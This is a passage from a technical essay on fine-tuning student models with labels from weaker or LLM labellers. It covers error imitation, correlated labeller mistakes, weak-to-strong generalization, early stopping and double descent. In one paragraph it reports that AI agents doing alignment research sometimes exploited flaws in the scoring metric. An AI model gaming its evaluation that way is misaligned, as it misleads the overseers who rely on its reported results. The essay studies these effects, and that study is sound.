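If the labeller's error rate is 8%, a one-point gain in accuracy on the reports it labels correctly offsets an 11.5-point loss on those it labels incorrectly. Overall accuracy is therefore most likely to fall late in training, when the student has little left to gain on the ordinary reports. The fall can never exceed the labeller's error rate, so imitating a labeller with a 2% error rate can lower accuracy by at most two points.

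The fall in the table need not be permanent. A student that copied the labeller perfectly would score 92.0%, more than in any of the three rows. The student in the last row scores less because it has learned nearly all of the labeller's mistakes while still making some of its own. If more data removed its own mistakes, expert accuracy would rise to 92.0%. For the fall to be permanent however much data is added, the student must once have been more accurate than its labeller. For example, a student with 0.98 and 0.70 in the two middle columns would score 95.8%, then decline towards 92.0% as it learned to copy the labeller.

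### Why a pretrained student starts out right where its labeller is wrong

A student without pretraining could learn what "clear of" means only from the labels, and would get it wrong from the start. A pretrained student has processed the phrase many times in ordinary text, where it indicates absence. It probably already has internal features that distinguish a report of a disease from a report that rules one out. The first few hundred examples mostly teach it which of these features to use, and since 92% of the labels agree with the true reading, it can fit that reading easily. A separate exception for "clear of pneumonia" becomes useful for fitting the labels only once enough examples require it.

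If all of the labeller's mistakes involve that phrase, the three training sets contain 40, 400 and 4,000 such mistakes. As a rough illustration, if pretraining counted as 200 correctly labelled reports containing the phrase, the correct label's share would fall from 0.83 (200/240) to 0.33 (200/600) and then 0.05 (200/4,200), much like the decline in the table. Real networks do not keep such counts, and the figure of 200 is arbitrary, but fixed prior knowledge must lose weight as the number of contradicting examples grows.

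### A study with nineteen fine-tunes

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (November 2026), Khan and Misri of Intel varied both the number of generated labels and the kind of error in them. They trained Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a ticket, and picks one option. The language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages to fit intended answers. The same model then answered each question in a second pass without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the messages for which the two answers matched.

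Of the 19 fine-tunes, four used all the messages with different random seeds, eight used smaller subsets, two tested the effect of longer training, and five used corrupted labels. The standard recipe was four passes. For comparison, the researchers also trained a simple classifier without pretraining, which looks only at which words and letter sequences occur:

| Training messages | Updates | Laya | Simple classifier |
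|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.4% | – |
| 143 | 12 | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| 281 | 16 | 74.6% | 61.8% |
| 564 | 32 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| 987 | 56 | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| 1,413 | 80 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,108 | 120 | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| 2,818 | 160 | 86.9% | 85.9% |

Accuracy rose and then flattened, with no clear fall. The final drop of 0.2 points is well within the margin of error, and most training-set sizes have only one run. Laya's lead over the simple classifier was 21.1 points with 143 messages (on a matched comparison) and 0.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, with all of them. What Laya knew from pretraining therefore mattered a great deal with few messages and hardly at all with the full set, which supports the account of pretraining given above.

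Since the number of passes was fixed, larger sets also meant more updates. Khan and Misri therefore retrained on the two smaller sets, of 143 and 564 messages, for 54 and 20 passes, to roughly match the full set's 160 updates. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points in each case, which closed 15% and 23% of the gap to the full set. Neither gain was statistically significant, and two ordinary runs on 564 messages differed by 2.3 points, so the number of updates probably explains only a small part of the curve. They ran this control only on clean labels, not on the corrupted ones.

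For those, they replaced a share of the training labels in one of two ways. With uniform noise, the replacement was a wrong option chosen at random. With confusable-pair noise, each right option was always replaced by the same wrong one, which was the one the clean models were most likely to confuse with it. They did not change the test labels.

| Training labels (all 2,818 messages) | Laya | Change | Simple classifier |
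|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | – | 85.9% |
| 10% uniform noise | 86.7% | −0.2 | 82.8% |
| 20% uniform noise | 83.5% | −3.4 | 79.1% |
| 40% uniform noise | 78.1% | −8.7 | 66.4% |
| 20% confusable-pair noise | 79.4% | −7.4 | 75.8% |

At the same error rate of 20%, errors that always replaced the correct option with the same wrong one did more harm than scattered errors. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set was as useful as about 1,100 clean messages with uniform noise, and about 455 with confusable-pair noise. Each noisy figure comes from a single run. They also chose the confusable options by looking at how the clean models behaved on the test messages, which may exaggerate the harm. Because they did not test a fixed but randomly chosen wrong option, the result cannot show how much of the harm came from errors piling up on one option and how much came from that option being plausible.

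Confusable-pair noise is also milder than a labeller's systematic errors. The flips are random within each class, so the right option still has 80% of the labels and its partner 20%, and the student cannot predict from a message which of the two it will get. Given enough data, most of this damage should disappear. Results for uniform noise hint at this, as the drop from 20% wrong labels was 5.6 points with half of the messages but 3.4 with all of them. No such comparison exists for confusable pairs.

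The study's main limit is that its test messages come from the same generator as the training messages and were also labelled by a language model. If Qwen consistently mislabels some kind of request, and does so again in the second pass, the mistake appears in both the training and test labels, and a student that learns it scores higher. The study can show how artificial errors affect a student, but it could not have detected a fall in expert accuracy caused by the generator's own mistakes. Khan and Misri had a model from another family relabel the test messages, and its labels differed on 3.5% of them. In 16 of the 33 disagreements over questions with named options, the new label was the confusable partner, compared with about nine expected from random choice. Real labelling errors therefore seem to favour plausible alternatives, though 33 cases is a small sample.

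### How language models err as labellers

Kim, Kang and colleagues compared artificial errors with a language model's real ones. GPT-4o-mini labelled items in several collections of linked books, products and articles. The researchers then made artificial versions of each dataset with exactly as many wrong labels, and trained the same classifier, a network called GraphSAGE that also uses the links between items, on all of them. The second column below is the share of right labels, which is also GPT-4o-mini's own accuracy:

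| Dataset | Right labels | Clean labels | Uniform errors | Errors to next class | GPT-4o-mini's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 69.4% | 87.0% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| WikiCS | 69.1% | 78.4% | 70.0% | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| Product-s | 69.7% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 76.0% | 65.5% |
| Children | 42.5% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 12.0% | 39.2% |
| History | 67.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| Photo | 64.4% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 66.1% | 59.3% |

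On History, a collection of 41,551 books, random errors in a third of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one point, while GPT-4o-mini's errors lowered it by almost 17. In all six datasets, the classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels ended up within about five points of GPT-4o-mini's own accuracy. This would be expected if the classifier imitated its labeller, although the study doesn't report whether it repeated the same individual mistakes. Cora-ML, which has only 2,995 items, is a partial exception. Uniform errors already lowered accuracy considerably there, and errors to the next class did more harm than GPT-4o-mini's errors.

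GPT-4o-mini mistakenly filed *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". A student model could easily learn to associate Islam with the Middle East and apply that to other books on Islam. Across ten sets of labels generated for Cora-ML, the language model's errors kept falling on the same items, while uniform noise affected different ones each time.

Thapaliya and colleagues found such clustering in all five of their datasets. Within a single class, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy in its best and worst groups differed by 55 to 71 percentage points on average in four datasets, and by 14 in the fifth, PubMed, a collection of medical papers. To check that their method did not create the pattern, they ran it on artificial errors that depended only on the class, and found no significant differences between groups. They then had a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, label the same items.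 They report that it still erred unevenly within classes on CiteSeer and WikiCS, but that its errors were less clustered on DBLP and PubMed. Better labellers may therefore have fewer such clusters of errors, but still have them on some datasets.

One study gives mixed evidence on whether errors that depend on the input do more harm than random ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to spot answers that a source text does not support, and tested it on labels checked by people. Its accuracy was 72.7% with clean training labels. With 15% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 73.2% for random flips, 70.1% for a language model's labels, and 68.4% and 69.8% for two imitations of human error. But by the F1 score, random flips did slightly more harm than any of the others. The paper's introduction states that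 input-dependent errors hurt significantly, while its results section reports no significant difference between the two kinds. Because the gaps are so small, the results section's more cautious reading is better supported.

### Asking again, or asking another model

A tempting remedy is to average over labellers: ask the same model ten times, or ask ten models once, and take the majority answer. This works to the extent that the errors are independent. If each pair of answers has an error correlation of ρ, then k answers carry as much information as

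$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The value can never exceed 1/ρ, however many answers one collects.

The correlation ρ is very high when the same model answers the same question repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models ten times each whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct. On the main set of questions, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten answers were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Repetition averages out random variation in a model's answers, but it does not correct errors the model makes consistently.

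Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. So although stronger labellers make fewer mistakes, they are more likely to share the ones they make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

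*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people per item. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made their nine votes worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The joint errors also leaned in one direction, since in about half of them the models answered "contradiction" where the human majority did not. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on about 29 of them. A student trained only on those 319 items would receive the wrong labels with nothing to mark them as doubtful.

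The most recent models also fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a standard set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The number is small, some reference answers may be faulty, and models can fail on the same problem by giving different wrong answers. Still, pairwise correlations seem to underestimate how often a whole group fails together.

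Choosing labellers from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim, when each does so at rates p₁ and p₂:

$$\text{shared error} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two labellers that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept only 1% of them if their errors were independent. Using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, the researchers measured error correlations of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Those correlations would raise the 1% to 4.2% and 3.3%. In their data on 15 open-weight models, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type of classifier, same-family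 pairs shared fewer errors, at 8.4% against 8.9%. The individual models' accuracy mattered more than their family.

### Double descent, a separate route to a fall

More data can lower accuracy even when all errors are random, through an effect called sample-wise double descent. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) described it for deep networks in *Deep Double Descent*. They argue that test error tends to peak when the training set is about the largest size that the training procedure can fit almost perfectly.

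Linear regression shows why. Take a model with d weights and n noisy examples. If n is well below d, many settings of the weights fit every example exactly, and the usual procedure finds one with small weights, which behaves moderately on new inputs. If n is well above d, no setting fits everything, so the noise averages out. Near n = d there is just one exact fit, and it often needs huge weights to reproduce the noise. For independent, normally distributed features, the noise adds to the test error its own variance multiplied by

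$$\frac{n}{d-n-1} \;\text{ if } n < d-1 \qquad\qquad \frac{d}{n-d-1} \;\text{ if } n > d+1$$

With 1,000 weights, the factor is 1.0 at 500 examples, 9.1 at 900, 10.1 at 1,100, 1.0 at 2,000 and 0.25 at 5,000. Increasing the training set from 500 examples to 900 makes the model much worse, but increasing it to 5,000 makes it better than it was at 500.

Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar reversal in translation models, where for some model sizes training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave worse results than training on 4,000. In their image experiments, the peak in test error was most pronounced when they had added wrong labels. Double descent occurs when the student fits almost all its training labels, including the wrong ones, so it is a form of memorisation. A student that makes two or three passes over its data usually fits far fewer of them, so double descent probably doesn't explain most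 falls in accuracy in ordinary fine-tuning. Double descent also lowers accuracy on held-back generated labels, whereas imitating the labeller raises it.

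## Does a strong model copy the mistakes of a weaker labeller?

The argument that accuracy can fall has so far relied on made-up figures, in which a pretrained student starts out right where its labeller is wrong, then loses that advantage as it learns the labeller's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested something very close to this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by fine-tuning large language models on labels from much smaller ones. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used the small model as a stand-in for the people. Their experiment is still the cleanest test of imitation because accuracy fell before the student had seen any example twice, so memorisation is an unlikely cause.

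### The design

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, which took about ten million times as much computing power for the largest as for the smallest. For each task, the researchers split the data in half. They fine-tuned a small model on the true labels of one half and had it label the other half, then fine-tuned a larger model on those generated labels. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the larger model on true labels to see how well it could have done, and they call that copy's accuracy the ceiling.

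The three kinds of task were yes-or-no questions converted from 22 public language datasets, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move, and reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred, so the "true" label is one person's opinion and will sometimes be debatable.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{labeller}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{labeller}}$$

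Suppose the labeller is right on 60% of test items, the student on 70%, and the copy trained on true labels on 85%. The PGR is (70 − 60)/(85 − 60), or 0.4. A student only as accurate as its labeller has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the copy trained on true labels has a PGR of 1. In this example, a PGR gain of 0.05 corresponds to 1.25 percentage points of accuracy.

| Task | Passes over the data | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
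|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | 2 | above 0.2 even with very weak labellers, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | near 0 with the smallest labellers, above 0.4 for some small gaps in size |
| Reward modelling | 1 | usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Student models beat their labellers in nearly every pairing, but the labels were not always useful. In chess, some large students with very weak labellers did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

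Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, a student that simply fits the generated labels should imitate its labeller perfectly. In the example above, its accuracy would drop from 70% to 60%, and its PGR to zero. This assumes that the student can reproduce the labeller's answers and that training succeeds in making it do so. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore gives a positive PGR only as long as the student has not fully learned to reproduce the generated labels.

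### A fall within a single pass

In reward modelling, the researchers trained each student for one pass through the data and did not stop early. Accuracy against the human labels typically rose throughout when labeller and student were close in size. When the size gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to drop well before the end of the pass. The training recipe was the same in both cases, so one pass of training does not lower accuracy by itself.

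The researchers then measured how much a student would gain if training stopped when it scored best on the true test labels. In reward modelling, the gain was about 5 PGR points. On the language datasets, it was 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched held-back generated labels. Stopping on generated labels therefore achieved only about a third of the possible gain. This is consistent with the student imitating the labeller, which would also improve its score on held-back generated labels.

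These figures are probably a little too high. Test accuracy fluctuates during training, so the peak is partly luck, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. On the language datasets, the second pass may also have added some memorisation, so reward modelling provides better evidence, even though the effect there is smaller. Developers without true labels also can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so the gains show how much accuracy is lost to overfitting rather than how much they could expect to recover.

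### Larger students repeat fewer mistakes

Students picked up mistakes from their labellers. After ordinary fine-tuning, a student often agreed with its labeller on more items than the labeller got right. If a labeller is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%.

Larger students repeated fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model has more capacity to imitate and they had not stopped training early to prevent imitation. They suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of other, smaller models when fine-tuning data is limited.

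The finding is weaker evidence about imitation than it looks. In a yes-or-no task, a student that does not repeat the labeller's wrong answer must give the right one, so repeating fewer mistakes is the same as being right more often on the items the labeller got wrong. A more capable model would probably do better on those items with almost any training. A small student may also share its labeller's mistakes because the same items are hard for both, rather than because it learned them from the labels. Comparing each student with a copy trained on true labels, on the items the labeller got wrong, would help show whether the shared mistakes come from the labels or from the difficulty of the items.

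The finding is consistent with the fall in accuracy during training. A small student might stay at 30% accuracy on the examples its labeller got wrong, while a large one reaches 60% and then falls to 45%. The large student has lost accuracy by imitating its labeller, but it still repeats fewer of the labeller's mistakes than the small one does.

How much a student imitates also depends on how easy the mistakes are to predict. Burns and colleagues tested this with sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places:

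- They trained simple classifiers on the internal features of a language model, giving the labeller only some of the features that the student had. The student could then copy its labeller exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate. When they flipped the same number of labels at random instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- When they put the errors on the longest texts in a dataset, fine-tuned students learned them much faster than they learned the errors of a real small model. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.
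- They wrote the labeller's answer into each prompt, so that the student only had to repeat it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

The pneumonia labeller's mistakes are dangerous by this standard because they all depend on one phrase. Student models may well imitate rule-based labellers like this more than they imitated OpenAI's small models. Burns and colleagues raise a similar concern about human labellers, because future models will be trained on so much human writing that they may predict human mistakes very easily.

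### The auxiliary confidence loss

To reduce imitation, the researchers added a second term to the loss that strengthens the student's own answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes", f_w is the labeller's probability, and f̂ is the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold t. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss extended to targets between 0 and 1. The formula has the same effect as training on a weighted average of the labeller's answer and the student's rounded answer.

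Suppose the labeller gives a "clear of pneumonia" report a 0.9 probability of pneumonia and the student gives it 0.3. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.9. With α = 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5, the student's answer rounds to 0 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so training moves the student further towards the right answer. But if the student has already drifted to 0.6, its answer rounds to 1 and the target becomes 0.975. The extra term reinforces the student's current answer, so it helps only where that answer is still right.

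Burns and colleagues raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half the items rounded to "yes". This rule suits their balanced datasets, but in a hospital where one report in twenty describes pneumonia, it would turn many correct negatives into positives. A developer would have to estimate the true share of positives from the labeller's output, which may be biased.

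With the smallest labeller and the largest student, the extra term raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also reduced overfitting to the labeller. Where the gap in size was large, using true labels instead of generated ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 percentage points without the extra term, but by only about 5 with it. But the term could not overcome errors that were trivial to copy. When the prompt included the labeller's answer, the average PGR was only 0.046.

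The benefit of the confidence loss was much weaker in a replication by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. It used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the labeller and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. The team excluded four datasets on which every model was nearly perfect, and the student beat its labeller on all 21 that remained. The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21. If the two were equally good, a count at least that high would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. But two tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the confidence loss must have done comparatively badly on some of the other five datasets. EleutherAI notes that OpenAI's own results show little benefit at roughly these model sizes. The replication therefore doesn't refute the large gain for GPT-4, but it gives developers of smaller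 models little reason to expect one.

More recent work has reached a much higher PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days on four promising earlier methods and reached 0.23 on a chat dataset, using a labeller with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. AI agents then raised this to 0.97 in five more days. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with access to an evaluation server, and the gains vanished in production. Computing PGR requires true labels, so anyone who uses it to improve a method is using true labels indirectly. A technical report from Anthropic adds that the agents sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring, and that the main bottleneck is designing metrics that agents can optimise without overfitting.

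### Why a good stopping time exists

Theorists have since worked out, in simple models, why accuracy rises before it falls. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025), Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues studied networks whose random first layer stays fixed, so training only changes how its outputs are combined. The labeller has few of these outputs, called random features, and the student has many. Both predict a number rather than a class, and the error is the average squared difference from the truth.

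Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, give exact formulas for the same setting. If the student is extremely wide and starts from zero, its output after training for time t is

$$f_t(x) = \sum_i \big(1 - e^{-\psi_i t}\big)\, c_i\, e_i(x)$$

Each e is a basic pattern in the inputs, c is how much of that pattern is in the labeller's output, and ψ is how fast the student learns it. At time zero the student has learned nothing. After unlimited training, every bracket equals 1 and the student reproduces the labeller's output exactly.

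The student learns simple patterns much faster than complicated ones. With inputs of 100 dimensions, each step up in complexity takes roughly 100 times as long to learn as the one before. If the true pattern is simple and the labeller's mistakes are complicated, the student will for a time have learned the true pattern but hardly any of the mistakes.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Let the truth consist of one simple pattern of size 1. The labeller outputs 0.9 of this pattern plus 0.3 of a complicated one that should not be there, so its squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1. If the student learns the two patterns at speeds 1 and 0.01, its error develops like this:

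| Training time | Error on the true pattern | Error from the copied peculiarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 0.1858 | 0.0000 | 0.1858 |
| 7 | 0.0102 | 0.0004 | 0.0106 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0360 | 0.0460 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

At its best, the student's error is about a tenth of the labeller's. It cannot go much lower, because the labels contain only 0.9 of the true pattern and nothing tells the student to add the rest. Oliveira and Paquette prove that this limit is general in their model. If the truth has size 1, then at every stopping time

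$$\text{student's error} \;\ge\; (\text{labeller's error})^2$$

A student's error can fall to 0.01 at best if the labeller's error is 0.1, and to 0.81 at best if the labeller's error is 0.9. Medvedev and colleagues conclude that no strong student can turn a labeller barely better than chance into an accurate model.

Stopping early also cannot teach the student a true pattern that is entirely missing from the labeller's output, because that pattern's c is zero. Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which a small part of the truth is too complicated for the labeller, and even the best stopping time improves on the labeller by at most a constant factor. Timing can be a problem even if the labeller has learned everything, because when the truth mixes a simple pattern with a more complicated one, the student may start copying errors before it has learned the complicated one.

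The theorems do not cover much of ordinary fine-tuning. They assume squared error, an infinitely wide student and a labeller with perfect training data. For the usual networks, Oliveira and Paquette's results also depend on an approximation that they checked by simulation but did not prove. Most importantly, the theorems assume that the student starts from zero, whereas a pretrained model may already have learned a pattern that its labeller has not. For pretrained models, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers another argument for early stopping. It proves, in its own simplified setting, that early stopping preserves what the student had already learned about other tasks.

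The good period also depends on the student learning the task before it learns the labeller's mistakes. A mistake tied to a single common phrase may be as easy to learn as the task, so the student may learn both at the same time. This is consistent with OpenAI's experiment, in which the student quickly learned to imitate errors on long texts.

### When the student can train to the end

Early stopping matters most when the student has enough capacity and enough generated labels to copy its labeller. With fewer labels, a student can sometimes train to completion and be more accurate than its labeller.

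*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its own features. The paper's artificial images contain easy signs of the class, hard signs, or both. In a picture of a dog, the face might be the easy sign and the tail the hard one. The labeller can use only the easy signs, so it labels images with both kinds correctly but does no better than guessing on images with only hard signs. The student can learn what the hard signs mean from the images with both kinds, and then classify images that its labeller could not.

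The student can learn the hard signs here because they often appear alongside easy ones, so the correct labels on those images carry information about the hard signs too. This is compatible with the rule that a student cannot recover what its labeller could not represent, because the patterns in the random-feature model are unrelated and labels based on one carry no information about the rest.

In a simulation, 30% of the images had only hard signs, and the labeller was right on 85.1% of test images overall. The number of generated labels then made a large difference:

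| Generated labels | What happened to the student's test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 75 | stayed close to the labeller's, although the student fitted every training label |
| 2,000 | rose above the labeller's and stayed there when training ran to the end |
| 20,000 | became nearly perfect early on, then fell as training continued |

With 20,000 labels, the student disagreed with most of the wrong ones when its accuracy peaked. Oh and colleagues prove that such an early peak exists when data is abundant, but they observed the later fall without proving it. Their explanation resembles the arithmetic of the 100 reports. Once the student fits the correct labels, they have little effect on further training, and the wrong labels on hard images have most of the influence. In their runs, the student's final accuracy was often similar to the labeller's or lower.

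They found a similar pattern with altered pictures of handwritten digits. Every student trained for 300 updates, each using its whole training set, regardless of the set's size. The student was 1.4 points worse than its labeller with 500 generated labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. The decline from 1,000 to 2,500 labels could be due to chance, because there were five runs per size and their results varied widely.

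A student can even beat a labeller that is the same kind of model. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analysed two linear models with p weights each, both trained until they fit their data exactly. With p or more generated labels, there is only one exact fit, which is the labeller itself, and the student's advantage is zero. With m labels, fewer than p, many sets of weights fit and the student takes the smallest:

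$$\hat\beta_S = P\,\hat\beta_T$$

β_T holds the labeller's weights and β_S holds the student's. P keeps the part of the labeller's weights that lies in the m directions covered by the training inputs, and discards the rest. The student is more accurate than the labeller if the discarded part contains more error than correct signal. This requires inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, and often a number of labels within a certain range. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) saw the upper end of such a range in language models, where adding more generated labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

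In this model, a shortage of labels limits overfitting, as early stopping does. A developer who generates many more labels removes that protection, even if nothing else about the training changes.

### Choosing a labeller by what the student inherits

If students inherit some errors and not others, the most accurate labeller need not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear students and squared error. In the simplest case, the student learns exactly the part of its labels that it can represent, and its error is

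$$\text{student's error} = \|f - Pf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2$$

where f is the truth, e is the labeller's error, and P keeps only what the student can represent. The first term is the error the student would have had with true labels. The second is the inherited part of the labeller's error.

A more accurate labeller can produce a less accurate student, because the student inherits only the errors it can represent. Suppose labeller A has a squared error of 5, of which the student can represent only 1, and labeller B has a squared error of 3, all of which the student can represent. A student trained on A's labels inherits an error of 1, while one trained on B's inherits an error of 3. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the labellers have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In their synthetic test with structured errors, the rank correlation between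 a labeller's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions. They designed the test themselves and leave open how often such cases arise in practice. In OpenAI's experiments with fine-tuned language models, equally accurate label sets also gave widely different values of performance gap recovered (PGR), depending on the type of error.

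More generated labels cannot show which labeller is better. Li and Cai describe two situations with the same inputs and generated labels but different unknown true labels, so only the true labels can distinguish them. In one, a student trained on the first labeller's labels has an error 1 higher than the labeller's, and in the other, 3 lower. A developer with several candidate labellers should therefore train a student on each one's labels and compare the students on expert labels, because comparing only the labellers can lead to the wrong choice.

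## How often does expert accuracy fall when generated examples are added?

In published experiments, accuracy on human labels levels off more often than it falls as developers add generated examples. Too few researchers have varied the number of generated examples while testing on human labels for anyone to estimate reliably how often accuracy falls. Several well-known comparisons use a single training size, so developers can use them to judge whether generated labels are good enough, but not whether adding more generated examples would help.

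### Falls with a fixed labeller

Hedderich and Klakow saw accuracy fall when they added many generated labels to the training data for a model that recognises names. They had 2,036 words with human labels and a much larger text labelled automatically from lists of names. Training alternated between a pass over the human labels and a pass over a fresh random sample of the generated ones, which ranged from half to 50 times the size of the human-labelled set. F1 rose until the sample was five times as large as that set, about 10,000 words, and then fell. It fell even though the model had an extra layer to account for the labeller's typical errors. Training for too long can't explain the drop, because the researchers kept the best of 40 passes according to a separate development set.

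Larger samples in this experiment added few new words and mainly shifted the balance of training toward generated labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding examples. Every sample came from the same text of roughly 200,000 words, and with samples of 10,000 words the student would already see most of it over a full run. At the largest size, the student processed 50 words with generated labels for every word with a human label. Hedderich and Klakow suggest that the noisy data became too dominant. Accuracy might not drop in the same way for a student trained only on generated labels, because there are no human labels to outweigh. Hedderich and Klakow trained one such student, with a different method of correcting for errors, and its F1 was 38.8%, close to the 36% that the lists had scored on the training text.

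In *Generating Training Data with Language Models*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2022) chose each label first and had the language model CTRL write a text to match it. For film reviews, the prompt was "Rating: 5.0" for a positive review and "Rating: 1.0" for a negative one. They fine-tuned a classifier on the texts whose words CTRL had given the highest average probability. They tested it on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, where it had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy improved and varied less between runs as the training set grew, but it fell slightly at 10,000 texts.

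Meng and colleagues think accuracy fell because of how they selected texts. If the pool holds 20,000 texts, a training set of 1,000 takes the best 5%, while a set of 10,000 takes the best half. The added examples are worse, so the share of wrong labels rises as the set grows. Another experiment supports this explanation. When they picked the same number of texts at random instead of by rank, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.7% on sentence pairs and from 92.8% to 91.3% on film reviews. A direct test would enlarge the pool along with the training set, so that every set takes the same top share. They propose this as a remedy but give no results for it, so the classifier may also have learned patterns in CTRL's text that only became learnable with more examples.

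In another experiment in the same study, the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on half of a set of human-labelled sentence pairs, keeping the other half for development, and then continued with generated pairs. The generated pairs raised accuracy when the full human-labelled set had 32 or 64 pairs per class, made no difference at 128, and lowered accuracy at 256. This fits the earlier argument that a lasting fall requires a student that was once more accurate than its labels. A classifier that has learned from 128 good examples per class, half of the largest set, has more accuracy to lose than one that has learned from 16 or 32. Hedderich and Klakow saw the opposite pattern when they left out the error-modelling layer, as generated labels lowered accuracy with the fewest human labels and raised it with more. The amount of human data alone therefore doesn't determine whether generated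 examples help or hurt.

### When a model labels its own training data

Accuracy falls most in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes several answers to a problem and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The reward normally depends on a known correct answer, but in majority-vote training it depends on whether an answer matches the model's most common answer to that problem. The model therefore generates its own labels, which change as it learns.

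Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied this to the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts per problem. They trained it on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems with known answers. For all three training sets, peak accuracy was about twice the original model's. When the model was trained on the hardest set, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. A model trained on the correct answers kept improving.

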